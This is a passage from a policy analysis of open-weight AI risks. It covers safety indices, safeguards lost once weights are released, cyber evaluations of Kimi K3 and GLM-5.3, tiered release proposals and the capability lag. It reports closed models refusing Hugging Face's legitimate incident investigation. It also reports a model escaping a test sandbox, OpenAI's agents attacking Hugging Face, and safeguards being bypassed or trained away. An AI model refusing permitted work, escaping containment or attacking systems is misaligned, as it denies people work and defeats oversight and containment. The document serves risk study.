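Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six domains and a D- for information sharing. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. It said that because its models are open-weight, businesses can decide how to adapt them and build in the safety controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models check those companies' power.

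Mistral has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. A company that publishes its weights can hardly score well on it. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release weights and scored more than twice as high as Mistral, and Meta wrote a framework that covers open releases.

The argument about customers works for a bank that wants to add filters to its own system, but not for a criminal, who has no reason to add any. Publishing a framework is one way to make release decisions less private, because outsiders can see and criticise which test results would stop a release. Mistral also decides in private whether to release a model, and outsiders have no say in that decision even though they can inspect the model afterwards.

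Mistral more likely lacks a framework because its leaders do not think the danger is serious. The Future of Life Institute found them the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies. Mistral's own test results make this view harder to defend. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Mistral Large 4 scored below at least five Chinese open models on a general index of ability. Yet it solved 81.7% of tasks on one end-to-end cybersecurity test, which Mistral advertised as the highest score of any model. It scored only 51% and 16% on the other two tests in the same cyber index, so it can't be called the most dangerous hacking model on the strength of one result. Still, the high score shows that a company can trail in general ability and build a model strong enough in one dangerous field to need a threshold.

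The Institute's evidence also ends four months before Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for outside testing. That decision might have raised Mistral's risk-assessment score, since external testing before release is one of the domain's six indicators, but Mistral would still have lacked a framework.

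## What happens to a safety commitment once model weights are released

Mistral could spend three weeks testing Large 4 with outsiders because nobody else had the weights yet. Once it published them, many of the measures in a typical safety framework would not have applied to the downloaded copies. Open-weight developers that sign the same commitments as closed ones have to keep them in different ways.

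### Which safeguards survive

In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI distinguished safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it. Refusal training is in the model because it changes the weights. Filters and account monitoring are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights does not receive them.

| Measure | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
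|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a user finds a way round it | Works until someone trains it away |
| Filters | The developer can tighten them at any time | Absent unless the person running the copy adds them |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot abuse across many accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| User vetting | The developer can reserve the strongest abilities for customers it has checked | Anyone can download the model |
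| Correction after release | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible once other people have copies |

Refusal training is the only one of the six that is retained in the released weights, and users can remove it. CAISI says that safeguards for open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic made a version of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, that refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks. An attacker may not have to do this work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models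 with the safeguards deliberately removed. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), adds that users can also weaken safety training by accident when they adapt a model for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Refusals also protect less against misuse in an open-weight model than in a closed one, even if nobody has altered the model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, it never refused. Security researchers do the same kind of work legitimately, so the wording of a task often doesn't reveal why someone wants it done. The developer of a closed model can check who the customer is and what else the account has been doing, but it can't do this for a model people have downloaded, so whether that model refuses depends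 on the prompt alone.

Companies that host open models keep some control over how they are used. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster points out, so most people will rent access from a cloud provider, which can filter requests and close accounts. Moonshot and Alibaba already seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models, and developers could also ask for monitoring in their licences. Monitoring by hosts would cover ordinary customers and careless criminals, but not a well-funded group with its own servers. Licences have a poor record of restraining such groups. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence prohibited.

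Keeping key information out of the training data is probably the most durable protection, and Webster mentions it as one defence against biological misuse. Someone could later train the model on the missing material, but would first need to have it and understand it. Researchers are also working on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and on models that resist tampering. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined attempts to undo them. Preventing cyberattacks this way is harder still, because a model that can find and repair a flaw already has most of the knowledge an attacker needs.

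An open-weight developer has to keep nearly all of its meaningful safety promises before release. It can test the model with the refusals removed, leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, warn the people whose software is at risk, and withhold the weights if the test results are bad enough. After release, it can publish what it learns and be more careful with the next model. The Seoul commitments let a company release a dangerous model if safeguards bring the remaining risk below its threshold. Safeguards do little to reduce the risk from open weights, so the company has to judge the risk from what the model could do without them.

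### Kimi K3

Moonshot, which has signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to build the most powerful attack it can, from causing a crash to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June. But Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

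The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about twenty machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and deliberately includes a route to the end.

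The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but a member of the public would have to get past those safeguards first. For an attacker with no special access, an open model that reaches step 17 and does not refuse may therefore be more useful than a closed model that could reach step 28 but blocks the attempt.

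According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule under a restrictive licence. The evaluation had appeared only four days before the deadline, which left little time to change anything.

In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, during a test by the security firm Frontier Security, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It did not go on to attack other companies' websites. Frontier had built the test with free software from AISI and did not need Moonshot's cooperation. The episode matters for loss of control because anyone who runs an open model becomes responsible for containing it, and many will have less experience than Moonshot or Frontier.

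Moonshot later limited the cyber functions of its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Limiting what a model can do is likely to last longer than training it to refuse. However, the change did not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded, and anyone who prefers the less restricted model can keep using it.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and reported the following scores on CyberGym, where a model has to find known vulnerabilities in source code and prove they are real by triggering errors.

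| Model | Developer | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 84.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 83.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 77.2% |

These are Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 solved only about eleven more of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks than Fable 5, and Z.ai's result comes from a single run. *GLM-5.3* reports that the new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Fable 5's 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%.

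Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's cyber ability still grew faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai wanted a model that was better at discovering flaws and also got one that was much better at exploiting them. A developer that deliberately teaches a skill so close to a dangerous one has good reason to decide beforehand how much of the dangerous skill it will accept, but Z.ai had published no such limit.

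Z.ai held back the model's weights for about two weeks. During that time, customers could use the model through Z.ai's service, while selected security partners examined it under controlled conditions. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

A developer can use a delay like this to learn what its model can do, and it can still cancel the release while the weights are private. But Z.ai gave the approximate release date at the start and did not say what result would make it change its mind. It also planned to strengthen the model's safeguards, which would make casual misuse harder but would not stop anyone willing to alter the model.

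The delay could also have given defenders a head start. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. Developers may already have fixed some of the confidential ones, since they often fix a flaw before announcing it. Even so, two weeks is very little time for that many projects to check the reports, write fixes and get users to install them.

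Anthropic gave defenders more time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper counts the months before GLM-5.3 appeared as the defenders' head start.

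Z.ai also seems to have published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before those of the main model. That would have undermined the delay, because the smaller model is dangerous too. Anthropic's researchers later used it to build a working exploit from publicly known flaws. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40.

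Tests after the release suggest that Z.ai's extra work on safeguards achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so outside confirmation is useful, and the security firm Irregular provides some. In its tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar assessment.

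Anthropic's tests also support Z.ai's warning about the model's abilities. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai was right to wait, but it treated the delay as a fixed period when it was more important to decide what conditions had to be met before the delay ended.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had tried a more demanding approach a year earlier. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, for more safety testing. It retrained the models under controlled conditions to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous they became. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and published the weights.

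Testing an open-weight model with its refusals removed is a better test than counting how often the released version refuses. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it did not test any version without the built-in refusals. OpenAI tried to estimate the upper end for gpt-oss by doing what an attacker would do. This precaution proved realistic, as hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

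Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the model against a changing baseline, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The changing baseline is the most serious of these problems, and Meta's earlier "uniquely enable" condition had the same weakness. An absolute threshold, such as whether the altered model could help a novice make a biological weapon, would stay fixed.

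The test also did not become a standard. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run such evaluations privately, but outsiders could not check. The method is still the most useful part of OpenAI's example, because another developer could adopt it without adopting OpenAI's conclusion or its whole framework. A smaller company might struggle to pay for the specialists, but Z.ai and Moonshot could not credibly claim this after training models that compete with the leading ones.

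### The case for releasing weights

The best argument for open release is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. A new open model matters to a criminal group only if it enables an attack that the group could not manage with older models, ordinary hacking tools or hired help. If it doesn't, withholding the model would do little to prevent harm.

Webster makes a version of this argument about threats to China. Mythos found old flaws in important software with the help of a team of experts and Anthropic's computing power. A release would change much only if there are attackers who have the skill, computers and motive, and have so far lacked only a good enough open model. Webster is unsure whether such attackers exist.

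This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of harm. Still, the $20.40 exploit suggests that computing power is not always a serious obstacle, although experts supervised that test. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek's model show that attackers already use open models. A better model could help them even if it did not enable novices to hack.

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from what the new model is compared with. If the comparison includes every existing model, Kimi K3 added nothing, since several closed models were better at hacking. If it includes only models that an unvetted attacker could use without interference, Kimi K3 was an advance on GLM-5.2. The second comparison is more relevant to misuse, because attackers don't benefit from an ability that a company successfully keeps from them.

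A series of small capability increases can also add up to a large one. By Z.ai's figures, the best open model scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in June, 32.2% in July and 54.4% in August. Moonshot could have argued that its July release added only about eight points to the best open model's score, but that release then became the baseline for judging GLM-5.3. Marginal-risk tests need a baseline older than the last release. Otherwise, several companies can together make a large change without any of them seeming responsible.

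A second argument is that these models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked American models to help investigate, but their safeguards made them refuse. Instructions for investigating an attack can closely resemble instructions for carrying one out. Hugging Face had no time to contest the refusals, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai has also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise its release of GLM-5.3, accept that the model's abilities can benefit defenders.

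The Hugging Face case is the best evidence in favour of openness, but it supports giving access to defenders more than giving it to everyone. OpenAI or Anthropic could have solved the problem by quickly giving a trusted company a less restricted model. An open model was useful because using it required nobody's permission. Any alternative has to be nearly as fast and has to reach volunteers who maintain small pieces of software as well as large security firms.

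Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have shown the testers a safer version than the one it gave the public. Frontier and Irregular could test Chinese models without becoming the developers' partners. Closed developers can restrict such testing, and outsiders have to trust them about changes they can't see. However, scrutiny of open weights after release can come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 more than three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. By then, CAISI could have warned people about a serious finding, but nobody could have withdrawn the model.

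The last argument is Mistral's, about the power of a few closed companies. Those companies' governments may also decide who can use the best models. Webster notes that the US government tried to control access to Mythos even after Anthropic had reduced the abilities of the public version. A university, hospital or foreign ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens between governments. This benefit is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* uses research on open science and open-source software to infer economic gains, and acknowledges little direct evidence on advanced open models.

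Developers can also lose control of models whose weights they keep private, as when OpenAI's own agents, running on a closed system, attacked Hugging Face. Misuse is therefore a stronger argument against open release than loss of control is, though a developer that keeps its weights private can at least shut its system down.

### A decision nobody can reverse

A developer that delays a release by mistake can still publish the weights later, but it cannot undo a mistaken release. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in a month. Many of these may be automatic or repeated, but Z.ai still could not find every copy. Users had also made 37 compressed versions, which run on less powerful hardware.

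This difference favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, but not forever, because the harm that an open model can add may shrink as software companies repair the flaws it can find and better defensive tools appear. A hacking model that would be dangerous in August could be much less so the following spring if defenders use the time well. Delay does less to reduce the danger of biological weapons, because nobody can repair the human body the way a company repairs a browser. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence before it releases a model that could help make a pathogen.

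The permanence of a release also has value. A hospital or foreign ministry can depend on the model because its developer cannot take it back. No arrangement can give honest users permanent copies while keeping the power to withdraw everyone else's. But a developer can choose who receives the weights, and when.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's leading abilities become available without the same safeguards. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly warned that open models with such skills would probably accelerate the threat. Others thought the alarm was excessive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. That was a fair reading of the July results, but Anthropic's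 tests of GLM-5.3 only two months later make it less reassuring.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed with a series of steps. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should open a model only as far as it can show that doing so is safe. Government institutes such as AISI would work with specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other fields to set the thresholds and tests. The developer would test its model against specific threats, and the results would determine the kind of access it offers:

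- for most models, anyone could download the weights, as now;
- for a model above a threshold but with clear scientific value, researchers could download the weights after proving who they are and that they can keep them secure;
- where even that is too risky, researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights;
- some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open access.

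The second step is modelled on medical research. The UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, gives access to approved researchers who meet its security standards. The comparison is imperfect because a leak of medical records harms the people in them but gives strangers little they can use, whereas one approved researcher who leaks the weights of a dangerous model makes it available to everyone. Verified downloads therefore suit only models whose leak would be tolerable, and controlled environments are safer for the rest.

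Both methods cost money and need staff to check applications. They also give someone the power to refuse applicants, which partly revives the concern about concentrated control. An independent body with published criteria and a quick appeals process would address that concern better than a developer's own list of partners, though it would take longer to set up. The proposal also has a wider weakness, because a developer that ignores the scheme can publish a model that others have agreed to restrict.

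Size is an unreliable basis for sorting models into tiers, although it is easy to check. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the main GLM-5.3 model, and could still produce a working exploit. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained all its new abilities from later training. The tests therefore have to measure what a model can do, and developers have to repeat them after any major round of training.

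Z.ai and Mistral have tried a simple version of tiered release, giving access to selected partners first and the public later. Neither published the conditions for extending access to the public. Z.ai could have promised to withhold the weights until the maintainers of the most important projects had fixed the serious flaws and outside testers had measured the model with its refusals removed. This would have tied the release to the work that the delay was supposed to allow, though it would not have stopped someone from misusing GLM-5.3 later.

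## How far the followers are behind the leaders

When a developer delays a dangerous release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the delay helps only until another company publishes a model with the same abilities. How long that takes depends on the capability lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and seven months. They differ because researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up.

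### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. Epoch then averaged the time between the two dates over all the days.

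The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is generous, because the open model could score lower in the other 95%. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

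Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. On a strict comparison, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for its score ran from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it could count as matching a more recent model.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found that open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the six-month estimate looks more realistic than the four-month one.

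Both figures may still be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. Epoch also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, was further ahead than its public products suggested when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

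### The lag on cyberattacks

An average over many benchmarks is a poor measure of any one danger. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

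The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest usually need more than ten years of it. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so there is little evidence of how the models compare at the most dangerous level of skill.

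The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network, including the 32-step exercise that AISI later gave to Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, and AISI's headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because the model can't sustain a long plan.

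AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. A company four months behind on hacking could be much closer to the leaders on biology, or much further behind. AISI also says the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. This emphasis counts against GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's own figures leads on finding known vulnerabilities but is well behind on exploiting them.

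Other measures put the lag at roughly three to seven months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, rated cybersecurity tasks by how long they take human experts and found open models about 5.7 months behind (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Outside cybersecurity, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on a general index of ability after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built furniture.

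| Source | What it tested | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability, one public index | June | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, many benchmarks | January to May | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | July | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Cyber tasks timed against experts | First half | 5.7 months |
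| Lee and Barry | Cyber benchmarks, mostly exploits | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | September | About 7 months |

The October figure for cyber is higher than AISI's July result for short tasks, but the two come from different tests of different models, so the table can't be read as a trend. AISI's own comparison with 2025 is better evidence that the cyber gap narrowed up to mid-2026, because the same organisation did similar testing both times. The table is more useful for comparing types of test. The shortest lags come from broad indices of public benchmarks, and the longer ones from tests in which a model has to complete a whole practical task.

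### What closes the gap

Followers can train models with much less computation than the leaders used. According to Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-5, though Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Part of the reduction in computation comes from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time.

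A follower also knows what is possible, and often how to do it. In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek had a rival, R1, by the end of January 2025, and Epoch AI describes R1 as matching o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so the next company did not have to work out the method itself.

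R1 also shows how much a developer can gain by continuing to train a model it already has. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which scores 133 on Epoch's index. The version of R1 released in May 2025 scores 142, although Epoch estimates that total computation had grown by only about a fifth. That nine-point gain is larger than the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Z.ai similarly built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2. A follower can therefore gain a dangerous ability within months, without the large training run that might give warning of it.

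Distillation is the most disputed method. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which Anthropic and OpenAI forbid in their terms of service.

Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models between April and June 2026, which Alibaba denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the best evidence is in Anthropic's account records and Alibaba's training data, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Even if Anthropic is right, the alleged campaign cannot explain how Alibaba got close to the leaders, because a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max had already reached 150 on Epoch's index by 20 April, level with GPT-5.

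Distillation may also be less useful for dangerous skills than for ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at building exploits. The likely mechanism is that when a closed model refuses to write exploits for the public, a company that copies its answers gets refusals instead of examples. The leaders' safeguards would then slow down their imitators as well as criminals. But this protection would end once a follower trained the skill directly, as Z.ai did by having GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments.

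### What holds followers back

The main obstacle for Chinese developers is a shortage of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Developers need chips to run many experiments before training a large model, to train it, to generate material for later training, and to serve customers. A company short of chips can do more of one only by doing less of another.

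More computing power does not guarantee a better model. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the computation, though it came out five months later and the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. This suggests that a chip shortage makes it harder to take the lead than to catch up with a rival. The methods described above all work best when another company has already built a comparable model.

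The leaders are also improving. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's index by November 2026, compared with 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April. When the leaders speed up, followers can remain the same number of months behind while the difference in ability widens. The followers also reach each dangerous level of ability sooner than the old trend would have suggested.

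### Does danger follow capability?

When a follower matches a leader's earlier abilities, the danger may differ and can in some ways be greater. AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

Price matters as well. At advertised rates, one long run at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help a great deal if V4-Pro can sometimes manage every crucial step, but not if there is one it can never manage.

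Using more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, on each attempt can also make up for a weaker model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, an improvement of that size would take about ten months, which is longer than the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and open ones may not benefit as much. Still, a lag measured on equal budgets could lead defenders to underestimate an attacker who pays for more tokens.

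The indices in Concordia AI's risk monitor rise when models get better at dangerous tasks and fall when their safeguards improve, so a capable model with strong protections can score lower than a weaker one with none. In early 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety on loss of control had not. In the summer it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These findings suggest that models' growing abilities have added more risk than better safeguards have removed.

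The index has no natural unit and does not measure how many attackers exist or how well their targets have prepared, so a severalfold rise in it does not mean that several times as many people will be harmed. It also suits closed models better than open ones, because extra refusal training should lower an open model's index without making copies with their refusals removed any less dangerous. For open weights, the measure of ability alone is a safer guide to misuse.

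The finding on loss of control is harder to dismiss in this way, because most people who run an open model have no reason to make it less obedient and so will get the behaviour its developer trained into it. If developers are improving refusals but not obedience, their users will be running more capable agents that are no less likely to act against instructions.

### What several months are worth to defenders

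A lag helps defenders only if they can use the stronger model before attackers can. Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start with Mythos Preview, but Fasano and colleagues wrote five months after its announcement that models with similar abilities had reached malicious users. Defenders had only months, though Epoch's figures leave some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 is that close to Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 to the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That means roughly the time of Mythos Preview if they counted back from October, when they wrote, but the weaker models of January or February if they counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August.

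To use that time, they have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix, and get people to install it. AI has made the first step much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it gained access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous fourteen months.

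Many software projects, unlike Mozilla, have no paid engineers. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it had confirmed 1,587 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of these, and by 22 May they had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. A longer lag would help these projects, but so would money and staff.

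Publishing a security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who can work backwards from the fix to the flaw can attack users who haven't yet installed the update. Working backwards this way used to require rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish that source code.

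Open models can now build exploits too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For about $1,000 per release, it built exploits for six Firefox releases, each needing only one click from the victim. In this situation, open models' lag behind the leaders no longer protects anyone, because a weaker model can easily exploit flaws that defenders found with a better one. The delay that matters is the one between a fix becoming public and users installing it.

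A lag of several months therefore helps a company that can repair its software and update its users within days far more than it helps a hospital with old equipment that nobody can take offline, or a business that installs updates twice a year. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. On that view, defenders should use the lag to shorten their own delays, since faster updates will still protect them when the next open model arrives.

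## Whether the least careful developer sets the level of risk

How much leading companies achieve by putting safeguards on their own models depends on how their precautions combine with those of other developers, and this differs between misuse and accidents. The safeguards may seem to achieve little if quick repairs are the best protection against the next open model.

### Three ways efforts combine

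Economists have studied this problem in public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone whether or not they helped to pay. They usually assumed that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. A community's protection may depend only on its least generous member's contribution (the weakest-link rule) or only on its most generous member's (the best-shot rule).

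Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the combined work of all the builders, so does the city's safety. If the enemy can cross at the wall's lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever built that stretch. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best builder.

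| Rule | What sets the level of protection | The AI harm it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Misuse, because an attacker can choose between models |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Accidents, because each developer's systems can fail separately |
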